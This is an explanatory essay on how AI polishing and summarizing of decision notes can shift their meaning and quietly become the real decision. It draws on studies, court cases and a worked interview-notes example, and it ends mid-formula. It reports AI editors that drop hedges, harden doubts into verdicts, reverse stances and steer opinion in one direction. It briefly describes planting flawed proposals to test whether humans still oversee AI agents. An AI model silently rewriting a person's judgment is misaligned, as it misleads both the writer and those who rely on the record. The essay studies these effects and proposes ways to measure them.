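# When an AI assistant that edits human work becomes the real decision maker

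## How AI editing enters a human decision

People who make decisions about others usually have to write something down, such as an interviewer's notes, a teacher's comments on an essay, or a judge's reasons. Many of them now run that writing through an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, which is built on a large language model (LLM), and then sign the edited version. *Editing* here means any change an AI makes to text in which a person has recorded a judgment, from grammar fixes to full rewriting. The *decision maker of record* is the person or body that signs the decision and answers for it. Whether they also made the decision in substance depends on how the editing changed the text and who read it afterwards.

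Using AI to write and edit at work is common, at least in the United States. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracking page, 53% of employees in August 2026 used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, also from Gallup, found that writing and editing was the most common use in the second quarter of that year, reported by 51% of AI users, or roughly a quarter of the workforce. Nobody knows how much of this text is used to make decisions about other people. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025) pointed out that the data from one survey could not separate managers who organize material for a performance review from those who ask a chatbot whom to lay off.

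### The interview-notes case

Suppose a manager interviews a candidate for a job leading a small team. Afterwards she types rough notes:

> Knows the scheduling system well. Vague about the row with his last team, maybe nerves. I'm not sure he's ready to lead yet. Would like to see him again.

She asks an AI assistant to tidy them up, and gets this:

> The candidate has strong knowledge of the scheduling system. He provided limited detail about a conflict with his previous team. He is not yet ready for a leadership role.

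She reads it, sees nothing wrong and forwards it. A panel of three rejects the candidate without having met him or seen the rough notes.

Every sentence in the polished version is based on something the manager wrote. But it leaves out the possible excuse for the candidate's vagueness and her wish for a second interview, and it states her verdict without the doubt she expressed. The panel might have called him back if it had read the rough notes, but the two texts alone aren't enough to tell. It might still have rejected him, for example because another candidate was far stronger.

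### Polishing, summarizing, drafting and recommending

The manager could have asked for other kinds of help, and each would have left her and the panel with a different share of the work.

| Request | What the AI produces | What stays with the human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polishing | The manager's notes in better wording, with the meaning supposedly untouched | The judgment, the evidence and the choice of what to mention, plus the job of catching any change |
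| Summarizing | A shorter version of her notes, or of several interviewers' notes | The judgment, but no longer the selection of points that reach the panel |
| Drafting | New text, such as a full assessment written from a few bullet points or a transcript | Approval and correction. A manager who had no settled view beforehand may take hers from the draft |
| Recommending | A proposed outcome: "reject", a score, a ranking | Accepting the proposal or departing from it |

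Polishing and similar tasks probably account for most requests for AI help with writing. The United Nations University reports, from a study of ChatGPT messages, that two-thirds of writing requests are to modify, edit or translate the user's own text. The data are from 2025 and cover all kinds of writing, so they are only a rough guide to what managers or teachers do.

These labels describe what the person asked for, but the output can go further. If a manager asks only for tidier prose and the assistant changes "I'm not sure he's ready" to "he is not yet ready", it has drafted a new judgment. If it summarizes three interviewers' notes and ends with "overall, a weak candidate", it has made a recommendation. This matters because employers tend to write their AI policies around the request, and some laws exempt tools that only edit or organize text.

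### Four routes to the outcome

An edit affects the candidate only if it influences the panel's choice. It can do this by changing the record, the writer's own beliefs, the weight a later reader gives the case, or the options that anyone considers.

AI editing can enter a human decision most directly by changing what the text says. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 86 essays about self-driving cars, which university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The models revised the essays under five different instructions, one of which was to fix the grammar and leave the content alone. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America was not ready for such cars. After a grammar edit by Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the essay said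 that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The edit also removed "perhaps" and made America unready only until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The student's conclusion survived in a sense, but the reasoning now supported the opposite view.

The models also received an expert's feedback on each essay, so this "grammar" request was looser than the one our manager made. But the feedback alone does not explain the result, because students who revised their own essays with the same feedback changed the meaning much less, and in varied directions. The models shifted essay after essay in the same direction. Abdulhai and colleagues also found that the models changed the meaning even more without the feedback.

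Some uses of AI seem not to change what a person's writing says. In a separate experiment by the same team, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use an LLM however they liked. Those who consulted it for information or advice produced essays much like those of the unassisted group. Among those who let it write much of the text, the share of essays that took no side was 69% higher than in the unassisted group. Participants chose how much to use the LLM, so part of that gap may come from differences between the people. For example, those with weak opinions about money may be more willing to let an LLM write for them.

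Summaries also alter the record, mostly by flattening its tone. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize news interviews and product reviews. Another model labeled each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The label changed in about 22% of cases, nearly always into or out of neutral. Neither positive-to-negative nor negative-to-positive changes exceeded 2.2% for any model. About 6% of summaries also followed the opening third of the source noticeably more closely than the middle third, which could matter to a manager who describes a candidate's strengths first and her own worries later. The models were small or old by 2026 standards, and current ones may do better. But comparing tone labels would not detect a summary that kept the tone and left out the one disqualifying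 fact.

**The writer's beliefs.** The manager also reads the polished notes. If a panel member phones to ask about the candidate, she may well answer from the polished version and defend a firmer view than she held at the time. Experiments have found that writers' opinions can move toward those of an AI assistant, and *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) suggests how. In that study, 19 people wrote a short opinion piece about social media with an assistant that proposed text whenever they paused, then watched a playback of the session and described what they had been thinking. They had largely been asking themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion on the screen rather than what they thought about the topic. One said that a suggestion "kinda convinced me that the cons are more".

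The assistant in that study had instructions to take sides, and it interrupted people who were still working out their position. Our manager formed her view during the interview and wrote it down before using any AI. So this route should be weaker for polishing than for drafting, and weakest when the person has already written down a verdict.

Two accounts of the same facts can make a reader lean toward different decisions. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) examined AI summaries of legal cases, telling the model which legal role it was writing for. The role changed which facts and reasoning the summary included and which side it appeared to favor. A hiring tool told to write "for a busy executive" or "for the legal department" might change interview notes in a similar way, though the study didn't test hiring.

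Smaller changes of style may also matter. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. When an edit removes "I'm not sure", the panel loses the sign that it is reading one person's impression after one conversation, and the text looks like a finding.

There is little evidence that fluent prose by itself makes a case look better. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers chose AI-edited research abstracts 45% of the time, against 27% to 28% each for abstracts written wholly by people or wholly by AI. But this preference came from readers who knew which abstract was which. Readers who had to guess showed no significant preference. A panel that does not know an AI polished the notes is in the same position as the readers who had to guess.

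In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students legal complaints to analyze, with a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting of key passages, both, or neither. Highlighting cut the time they took by 30% with no loss of measured quality. The summary alone changed none of the performance measures. However, the students could also read the complaint itself, while the hiring panel has only the polished paragraph.

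**The options considered.** A text can influence a choice by leaving options out, even if it doesn't argue for anything. The manager's rough notes raised three options: hire the candidate, reject him, or meet him again. The edit removed the third, and a panel with a full agenda is unlikely to think of it on its own.

Bhat and colleagues measured a version of this in logs from 1,291 writing sessions, some with an assistant favorable to social media, some with a critical one and some with none. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favorable one wrote more about global connections. Both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone. The effect went beyond the text that writers accepted, which on average made up about 31% of their essays. In the study's interviews, some participants said they responded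 to a suggestion they disliked by writing a rebuttal, so the suggestion still determined their subject. An ordinary polishing tool isn't set up to favor a view and doesn't interrupt the writer, but it can still drop an option, as it did with the second interview.

### Automating the analysis without automating the choice

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides an established way to describe a machine's role in a decision. It splits the work into four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. In a hiring process, software that transcribes the interview acquires information, and a tool that summarizes the transcript analyzes that information. A tool that outputs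 "reject" selects a decision, and one that emails the rejection carries it out.

The analysis can determine the result even when the panel debates, votes and signs. This scheme counts decision selection as entirely manual when the summarizer is used, and polishing seems to automate even less. If *t* is the text the panel reads and *D* is the panel's way of turning a text into a decision, the outcome is *D*(*t*). Suppose the panel calls back anyone whose interviewer is in doubt and rejects anyone whose interviewer says "not ready". The rough notes then lead to a second interview, while the polished notes lead to a rejection. The panel applied the same *D* correctly both times, and the AI changed only *t*.

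An edit changes the panel's decision only if it alters a point that the panel's rule depends on, the case is close enough for that point to change the outcome, and the panel has no other way of learning what the manager saw. An outstanding candidate would still succeed after a good deal of careless editing, and a panel that had interviewed him could notice that the notes were too harsh.

So the stage at which a tool works is a poor guide to how much it influences the outcome. Risk scores in American criminal courts, for comparison, give the judge an explicit assessment of the defendant. A review by Nielsen and colleagues describes a 2019 analysis of 22 studies in which the scores appeared to reduce restrictive placements slightly, but the analysis found no significant effect after excluding studies with a risk of bias. An older study in the same review estimated that about half of the practitioners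 who had to use such tools complied only formally, and often decided against the score. A judge can see the score and discount it, but the hiring panel can't do the same with the removal of "I'm not sure", because nothing in the text shows that the words were there.

### Why the writer still feels in control

The manager could have put her doubt back. She had her rough notes, control of the text, and enough time. People in that position tend to feel that the text is theirs. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed said they felt this way because they could reject a suggestion, or accept it and change it later. One noticed having moved away from a neutral starting position but was comfortable with that, since they could always have taken the words back. Another said they hadn't been influenced, since they had turned some suggestions down. But none of them could choose which ideas the assistant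 showed them.

The right to change a text protects the writer only if something prompts her to use it. The usual prompt is disagreement, which a sentence can easily avoid causing. Several participants accepted wording they would not have written because it did not contradict what they meant. A manager who was already leaning towards that view would easily accept "He is not yet ready." An omission is even easier to accept, since there is no sentence on the screen to disagree with.

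Satisfaction with the result is also a weak warning signal. The heavy AI users in the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than unassisted writers rated theirs, yet were about as satisfied. Some writers do resist the assistant. Three of the 19 in the interviews found it a constant intrusion, and one typed fast to keep it from offering ideas. The assistant's opinions or style clashed with theirs, whereas the manager's polished notes mostly matched her views.

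## Choosing a test for who decided

The panel signed the rejection, the manager approved the notes, and the AI rewrote her doubt as a verdict. Which of them decided depends on what counts as deciding, and there are at least four tests for that. The tests agree whenever one person studies a case, makes up her mind and writes her own reasons, but they can disagree once an AI has edited the text.

### Four tests

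Under the *signature test*, the decider is whoever has the authority to decide and answers for the result. Its great merit is that everyone knows in advance who that is. The rejected candidate knows whom to complain to, and the panel can't escape responsibility by blaming the software. The test also avoids an endless search for influences. Colleagues, textbooks and the previous candidate affect decisions too, but nobody calls them deciders. American courts already treat lawyers this way. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), a law firm's review of such cases, describes a federal court in California that sanctioned a supervising partner over a brief he had never read, which his associate had prepared with an AI research tool.

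Under the *counterfactual test*, the AI was the decision maker if its text changed the outcome, regardless of anyone's title. This is probably what the candidate cares about most, since he either gets the job or doesn't. The question has an answer even when everyone involved is wrong about what influenced them, and the many edits that make no difference don't count as decisions. English arbitration law has a similar rule. Mayer Brown explains that a party who wants a court to set aside an award for a serious irregularity must show that the tribunal might well have reached a different conclusion without it.

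Under the *review test*, a decision is the human's if she was able and prepared to decide otherwise. A judge who checks a clerk's memo against the record and agrees with it has still decided the case, even if the memo changed her mind. People can therefore accept even important help and still be in charge. But the review must be substantive, and according to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), approval is substantive only when the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate the recommendation.

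Under the *reasons test*, the decision maker is whoever supplied the grounds. Grounds matter even when the outcome is the same, because a rejected candidate who knows whether he wasn't ready to lead or someone else was better can judge whether to appeal and what to work on. In law, the grounds can also guide later cases. Someone who picks an outcome and leaves somebody else to justify it hasn't shown that it was justified.

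The tests disagree about the interview notes.

| Test | Who rejected the candidate | What would change the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature | The panel | A change in who has the power to hire |
| Counterfactual | The AI, if the rough notes would have led the panel to call him back | A much stronger rival, because the panel would then have rejected him anyway |
| Review | Nobody, in the full sense | The rough notes, attached to the polished ones |
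| Reasons | The manager and the AI together | A ground of the panel's own, such as the rival's experience |

Under the review test, the manager and the panel could each reasonably think of the other as the safeguard, because only the manager had the evidence and only the panel could vote. Under the reasons test, the manager raised the question of readiness but the AI answered it, so the panel relied on a finding that no person had made.

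The tests give different results in a similar way when applied to a real dispute, *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (Quebec Superior Court, 2026). A clinic sought about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a health authority, and an arbitrator dismissed the claim because it had missed a deadline. None of the legal authorities he cited existed. According to Mayer Brown, he said he had drafted the award himself from the facts and the contract, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, without meaning to change the reasoning. He had not checked the authorities it added.

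The arbitrator signed the award, and if his account is right, the AI didn't change the result. But the AI supplied all the legal authority for his reasoning, and he didn't review the citations, though he could have. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) reports that the court annulled the award and held that he had "delegated part of his decision-making power". The judge noted that an award might survive "minimal or peripheral" use of AI, and that courts should consider how the use affected the award. Here the invented authorities were at the core of the reasoning, so the ruling was mostly about the arbitrator's reasons.

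### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. The person who has the first may not have the second. In their model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, which look alike until someone investigates. Some are so bad that choosing without investigating is worse than doing nothing.

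The superior learns what each project is worth with probability *E*, which rises with her effort. The subordinate learns it with probability *e*. If she is informed, she picks her own favorite. If only he is informed, he proposes his favorite and she approves it, because their interests overlap enough that his choice is better for her than a guess or no project. If neither is informed, no project is chosen. So the subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, even though she can overrule him.

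Suppose she is informed about one decision in five and he is informed about nine in ten. His proposals then settle 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of all decisions. She approves them because that is her best choice given what she knows, not because she is lazy. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency shift control further toward the subordinate. People who wait for the paperwork before getting involved are especially likely to lose control. One of their examples is the outside members of a thesis jury, who by then usually have to accept the thesis.

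The hiring panel is in the superior's position, with *E* close to zero. The AI doesn't quite fit the subordinate's position, because the subordinate in the model gains control by knowing more than his superior, and the AI had only the information the manager had typed. The manager was better informed, so she would ordinarily have had the real authority. She lost part of it because her knowledge reached the panel only through text that the AI had rewritten.

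### Human sign-off as a safeguard

Lawmakers often try to keep people in control by requiring a human to approve the machine's output. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 such policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. None of those seven defined "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggested three requirements. The reviewer must be able to disagree, must understand how the algorithm works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the algorithm.

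Green argues that even these requirements would offer little protection. In the studies he reviews, people who could override an algorithm often made the results worse when they did. Explanations sometimes made them trust wrong recommendations more, and people kept deferring to automated systems even after training and explicit instructions to verify. Most of this research concerns predictions and alerts, such as risk scores, rather than edited prose. A manager checking her own notes has one advantage that the people in those studies and the panel lack, because she knows what she meant.

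A human reviewer can still make a large difference. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a Michigan system that automatically accused people of benefit fraud. An audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a human reviewed the case. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that human review removed many errors but left an unacceptable number. The reviewed cases may also have differed from the rest.

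Sign-off can also put blame on the wrong person. Crootof and colleagues accept that it may be fair to hold a human responsible if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without those, she may be what earlier researchers called a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a result she couldn't control. Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Similarly, an employer that gives a panel two minutes per candidate could blame the manager for missing an edit.

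### Clerks, speechwriters and secretaries

People in authority have long had help with their words. Clerks draft judgments, speechwriters choose a politician's arguments, and secretaries tidy up letters, yet we don't usually say that the secretary runs the company. William Rehnquist, later Chief Justice of the United States, dismissed the idea that an eminent judge "would consciously abandon his own views" because a new law graduate told him to, but a clerk could also influence a judge without the judge realizing it.

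Bonica, Chilton and colleagues (2019), in *Legal Rasputins?*, tested whether clerks change the votes of US Supreme Court justices. They estimated clerks' politics from their political donations, which over 70% of the clerks had made, and looked at whether a justice's votes moved when the clerks changed. A justice who is becoming more liberal may hire more liberal clerks, which could produce the same pattern. To address this, they relied on the timing of hiring: justices usually choose clerks well before the clerks start, so the choice can't reflect the justice's latest change of mind. Clerks' politics were also linked to a justice's votes only in the term when those clerks worked there, which supports the view that the clerks caused the change.

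A justice cast about 4% more conservative votes in a term with his or her most conservative clerks than in a term with the most liberal ones. The difference was 12% in closely divided cases, 17% in high-profile cases and 22% in legally significant ones. Bonica and colleagues took this pattern as a sign of persuasion rather than delegation, since justices are least likely to delegate the cases that matter most. Peppers and Zorn's earlier *Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making* (2008) estimated that clerks' ideology had roughly a third as much effect as the justices' own, but its method was less able to separate the clerks' influence from changes in a justice's views over time.

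The objection is partly right, because influence alone doesn't make a helper the decider. Law clerks have influenced Supreme Court justices for decades without deciding the cases themselves. A justice persuaded by a clerk passes the review test because she heard the argument, could have rejected it, and knew who made it.

But even human help has drawn legal challenges. Russia asked Dutch courts to annul the Yukos awards, worth over $50 billion. It argued in part that the tribunal's assistant had played a significant role in analyzing the evidence and drafting the text, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Challenge of the Yukos Award*. The Hague Court of Appeal rejected all six of Russia's grounds, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Quebec court also compared AI to law clerks and research assistants, who may support an arbitrator as long as the reasoning and the decision remain the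 arbitrator's own.

But unlike an AI assistant, a clerk works for one justice, usually for one year, and clerks in different chambers lean in different directions. Justice Antonin Scalia often hired liberal "counter-clerks", perhaps to hear the other side. One AI model can edit the notes of thousands of managers at once, and its edits may all lean the same way, as they did in the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues. A candidate who applies to ten firms that use the same assistant could face the same distortion ten times.

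The AI also has no accountability. A clerk who leaves an awkward fact out of a draft can lose the justice's trust, or a career. An AI can explain itself on request, but it loses nothing if the explanation is wrong. The justice also knows which draft came from a clerk, whereas our manager asked for tidier prose and didn't realize she had received a new judgment.

One advantage of scale is that testers can run the same model on thousands of sample notes to find out which way its edits lean, which nobody could do with a clerk.

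### Two hard cases for the counterfactual test

Suppose the manager had typed "I'd rule him out at this stage" when she meant "I wouldn't". The AI corrects the slip because it clashes with her wish to see him again, and the panel calls him back instead of rejecting him. The edit changed the outcome, so under the counterfactual test, the AI made the decision. That seems wrong, because the edit brought the panel closer to the manager's actual judgment.

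One way to fix the test is to compare the panel's decision with the one it would have made from an accurate statement of the manager's view, rather than from her original text. By that comparison, the correction made no difference. But only the manager knows what she meant, so the AI should ask her to confirm the change rather than guess, even if its guess would be right.

The repair doesn't exempt an edit that corrects the judgment itself, because an edit can improve the outcome and still change who decided it. If the manager had been unfairly harsh and the AI softened her verdict, the panel might make a better decision, but the AI would have replaced her judgment.

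A mistake can also change an outcome without taking the decision away from anyone. Bonica and colleagues retell a story about Richard Posner, later a prominent judge, who misunderstood his instructions while clerking for Justice William Brennan and drafted an opinion for the side that was supposed to lose. The draft convinced Brennan and the other justices, who changed their votes. The case would apparently have gone the other way without Posner's mistake. But unlike the hiring panel, which had no earlier view of the candidate, the justices had already formed a view and could compare the draft with it.

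The other hard case is an AI that happens to recommend what the human would have decided alone. Suppose it recommends rejecting the candidate, and the panel accepts the recommendation within a minute, as it accepts every recommendation. The panel would also have rejected him if it had studied the file, so the AI didn't change the outcome. But if the AI had recommended hiring him, the panel would have hired him.

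We can ask what would have happened without the AI, which measures its effect on this case, or what would have happened if the AI had produced something else, which measures how far the panel depends on it. The answers can differ widely, as a simple version of Aghion and Tirole's model shows. Suppose only two projects are worth considering, and superior and subordinate prefer the same one 90% of the time. With the earlier numbers, the subordinate's proposals settle 72% of all decisions, including only about 7% where the superior would have chosen differently if she had been informed. Someone who counted only those differences would find little influence. But if his preferences later drifted away from hers, she would go on approving his proposals until she noticed.

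The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on the first kind of counterfactual in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It upheld a sentence although the judge had seen a computer-generated risk score, reasoning that he "would have imposed the same sentence regardless". Green objects that scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use them if they may inform only sentences that judges would have reached anyway. He also cites evidence that people often don't recognize when an algorithm has altered their thinking. A judge's assurance is therefore weak evidence even about a single case.

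### Which test for which purpose

Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers first settle what they want the human to do. They list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, protecting dignity and taking responsibility. The choice between tests also depends on what the test is for.

The signature test is the best starting point for liability. A rejected candidate needs to be able to hold someone responsible who can pay, and he shouldn't have to prove how software influenced a private meeting. But the organization should usually be held liable before the manager. Blaming her personally is fair only if she had the power, information, judgment and time that Crootof and colleagues require.

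The review and reasons tests are needed to protect the rights of the person affected. Sookman (2026) traces the Quebec ruling to the maxim that "he who decides must hear", which means that a litigant gets a real hearing only if the person who hears him also decides his case. That right doesn't depend on the result, so a candidate whom nobody properly considered has a complaint even if proper consideration would also have led to a rejection. The counterfactual test may still help decide the remedy, such as a new interview or compensation for a lost job.

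Safety monitoring needs the second form of the counterfactual test, which measures dependence. An ordinary override rate, the share of cases in which people depart from the AI's proposal, can't measure dependence by itself, because a panel that always agrees may be careless, or the AI may always be right. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) suggests a better measure for companies whose AI agents do a growing share of AI research, which is to plant flawed proposals for high-stakes decisions and count how many the humans override. American airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds.

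An employer could reverse the verdict in a few sets of polished notes, count how many managers catch the change, and stop the notes before they reach a panel. The results would probably overstate how well managers normally check, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, as Pistillo and colleagues point out. A reversed verdict is also much easier to spot than a missing "I'm not sure", so the employer would need to remove hedges like that from some notes too.

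## Checking whether the AI's text still says what the human judged

Planting reversed verdicts shows how many bad edits managers catch. An employer also needs to know how often the assistant makes them, which requires comparing what people wrote with what the AI returned. *Meaning drift* is a change in the stance, strength, content or emphasis of a text after AI editing or summarizing. Drift alone doesn't prove that an outcome changed. But if the panel can learn everything from the polished notes that it could from the rough ones, the edit is unlikely to change the decision.

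### What to score

Suppose a teacher writes this comment on an essay:

> The structure is good. I wasn't quite convinced by the section on costs, and the figures might be out of date, though I haven't checked. On balance, I think it's a pass.

She asks an AI to polish it, and gets this:

> The essay is well structured. However, the section on costs is unconvincing and relies on outdated figures. Overall, it merits a pass.

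A rater might score the two versions like this:

| Dimension | Original | Polished | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stance, from −3 (clear fail) to +3 (clear pass) | +1 | +1 | None |
| Strength of the criticism, from 0 (a guess) to 10 (certain) | 3 | 9 | +6 |
| Added claims | | The section depends on the figures | 1 added |
| Dropped claims | The teacher hasn't checked the figures | | 1 dropped |
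| Tone, from −3 (harsh) to +3 (warm) | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Checking only the verdict would miss the drift here, because both versions support a pass. But a second marker who read the polished comment might lower the mark for outdated evidence, when the teacher only suspected that the evidence was outdated.

Raters need rules for borderline cases. This table counts the change from "might be out of date" to "outdated" as a change in strength, so a rater who also listed it as an added claim would count it twice. Keeping the five scores separate is better than adding them up, because one dropped fact can matter more than a large change in tone.

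### Why counting changed words isn't enough

Letting software count the changes would take less effort, but the count doesn't show whether the meaning has changed. Word-level *edit distance* is the smallest number of words you have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Turning "I would not reject him" into "I would reject him" reverses the verdict with one deletion, so the distance is only 1. Turning "He was late twice in March" into "In March he arrived late on two occasions" takes six changes, even though the meaning stays the same.

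Edit distance treats all words as equally important, but a few short ones, such as "not", "unless" and "might", often determine what the judgment is. Software can do a first pass by listing every negation, hedge, name and number that appears in only one version. A person then has to decide whether each difference matters.

### Running the test

The employer should save the original text, the exact prompt and the model's version before anyone corrects the output. It also helps if the writer records her view as a number before using the AI, for example by rating the candidate's readiness from 0 to 100. Otherwise it may be impossible to tell whether an edit distorted her view or repaired a clumsy sentence.

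The next step is to generate several edits of each text, because a model can return different wording each time. Five edits from each prompt that staff actually use would be a reasonable start. If the assistant makes a criticism harsher in some edits and milder in others, the errors may roughly cancel out across many candidates, but they add up if it makes the criticism harsher every time. Even when the errors cancel out overall, a candidate who got a harsher version is still worse off.

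Raters then score the originals and the edits without knowing which is which. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues did this in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026). They asked 1,501 people in Britain to write paragraphs about political proposals, and had Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek write another version of each. The writers could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion. A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs on 29 attributes, including how extreme and how confident the writer seemed. About ten readers rated each paragraph, and the researchers didn't mention AI to them.

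The writers' own approval was a poor substitute for blind ratings. They edited the AI's text in only 23% of cases, and mostly made minor changes, yet readers rated the writers 7.8 points out of 100 more confident and 4.5 points more extreme with AI than without it. The distortion was smaller when the AI had a full paragraph to work from. Averaged over 20 of the attributes, asking the AI to "improve" a paragraph moved readers' ratings by 6.0 points and asking it to "rewrite" one moved them by 4.8, compared with 10.5 when the AI knew only how strongly the writer agreed with the proposal.

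Across all types of request, AI raised perceived confidence by 18.3 points for writers near the bottom of the confidence range and by 2.6 points for those near the top. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because people who already sound certain can't sound much more so. But the gap suggests that an employer should test hedged notes in particular, which are also likely to come from the close cases.

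Checking for added and dropped claims requires a separate step, in which raters see both versions side by side, in random order, and list what each contains that the other doesn't.

At least two raters should score each text, because a difference between versions means little if raters can't agree about either one. For yes-or-no questions, a common measure of agreement is *Cohen's kappa*, κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is how often two raters agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Suppose each rater finds an added claim in 10% of edits, and the two agree on 90% of edits. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of edits, so κ is only 0.44.

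In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026), two people judged whether polished reviews of scientific papers contained new technical information, and their agreement was κ = 0.68. The researchers had Google's Gemini answer the same question for a much larger set, and it matched the humans' agreed answer for 88% of 50 reviews. A model with that accuracy can help to compare two prompts, but it can badly overstate how common a rare problem is. If 5% of edits really added a claim, and the model were right about 88% of those edits and 88% of the rest, it would flag about 16% of all edits, and most of the flags would be wrong.

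Finally, a human editor should polish the same originals under the same instructions, and the raters should score those edits too. Human editors also make criticisms harsher and drop qualifications, so the AI's changes in meaning are worrying mainly where they exceed a human editor's. The editor should not be the writer, because the writer knows what she meant and can revise accordingly.

### How far light editing moves an essay

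In the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, the human baseline came from the students who had written the essays. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku were given five instructions: improve the essay generally, make only necessary corrections, fix the grammar without changing the content, complete the essay, and expand on its ideas.

Abdulhai and colleagues compared the models' edits with the students' own by turning each draft into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The models' edits moved the essays in a shared direction, into a region that no human essay had occupied. Completing and expanding the essays moved them furthest, but the minimal and grammar edits also moved them a long way.

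The wording also changed a lot. The researchers measured how much the mix of words in an essay changed, with 0 meaning no change. Students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Under the general instruction, Claude Haiku averaged 0.48, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions scored above 0.7. Even under the minimal instruction, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives. Revisions under the general instruction also contained more positive words (up 37% to 54%) and more negative ones (up 24% to 38%). A single tone score could hide these increases because they partly cancel out.

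None of these measures shows how often an essay's position reversed. An embedding reflects style as well as content, so an essay's embedding can change a lot while its conclusion stays the same. The main evidence for changed conclusions is a set of examples, such as the grammar edit that reversed a student's weighing of pros and cons. Blind raters could have counted such cases by scoring each essay's stance.

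### Edits that lean the same way

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured the stance of social media posts before and after AI editing. They had nine models edit Twitter (now X) posts on six contested topics, with each model editing each post 15 times. They used prompts such as "Write a more polished version of the following post" and a standing instruction to keep "the user's voice and meaning". Automatic classifiers then scored the originals and the edits from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor).

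The models' edits largely leaned the same way. For example, they tended to make posts more favorable to feminism and less favorable to atheism. With Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model that anyone can download, 61% of the edits of posts against feminism came out in favor of it, while 0.4% of edits went the other way. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the test, the figures were 19% and 0.9%. One writer had mocked the United Nations with "ice cracking in the summer?? SO ALARMING" and a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A model from the French company Mistral dropped both the sarcasm and the writer's position, turning this into a post about new research on thinning Arctic ice, with a hashtag calling for climate action.

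Some of these reversals are probably classifier errors. The classifiers scored 87% of the human posts correctly, and 82% of those on feminism. The researchers used only originals that the classifiers had scored correctly but couldn't screen the edits this way, so a mistake about an edit would look like a reversal. Random mistakes can't explain a gap as wide as 61% to 0.4%, though the classifiers might tend to score polished prose as favorable. When the researchers added political viewpoints to Gemma's instructions, the scores shifted in the expected directions, which suggests that the classifiers detect real differences in stance. Human raters would give a better idea of how large the shifts are.

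The main analysis left out posts that had switched sides, because a person would probably notice that. Gemma's edits still shifted opinion on every topic. These shifts changed how strongly a text took a side, which a manager would be much less likely to notice.

A model's stated opinions don't reliably predict how it will edit. Tsirtsis and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.41) between the views that models expressed and the lean of their edits. The models spoke well of atheism when asked, for example, but made other people's posts less favorable to it. An employer therefore has to test the assistant on the kind of text its staff write. Interview notes rarely take sides on politics, so edits to them may have a weaker lean, or one on a different subject, such as how people describe confidence or ambition.

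### How small shifts add up

The same researchers modeled what happens when people keep reading and reacting to one another's edited posts. Each person's opinion *x* runs from 0 to 1, and is updated in rounds:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *λ*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(0) + (1 − *λ*ᵢ) Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ *f*(*x*ⱼ(*t*))

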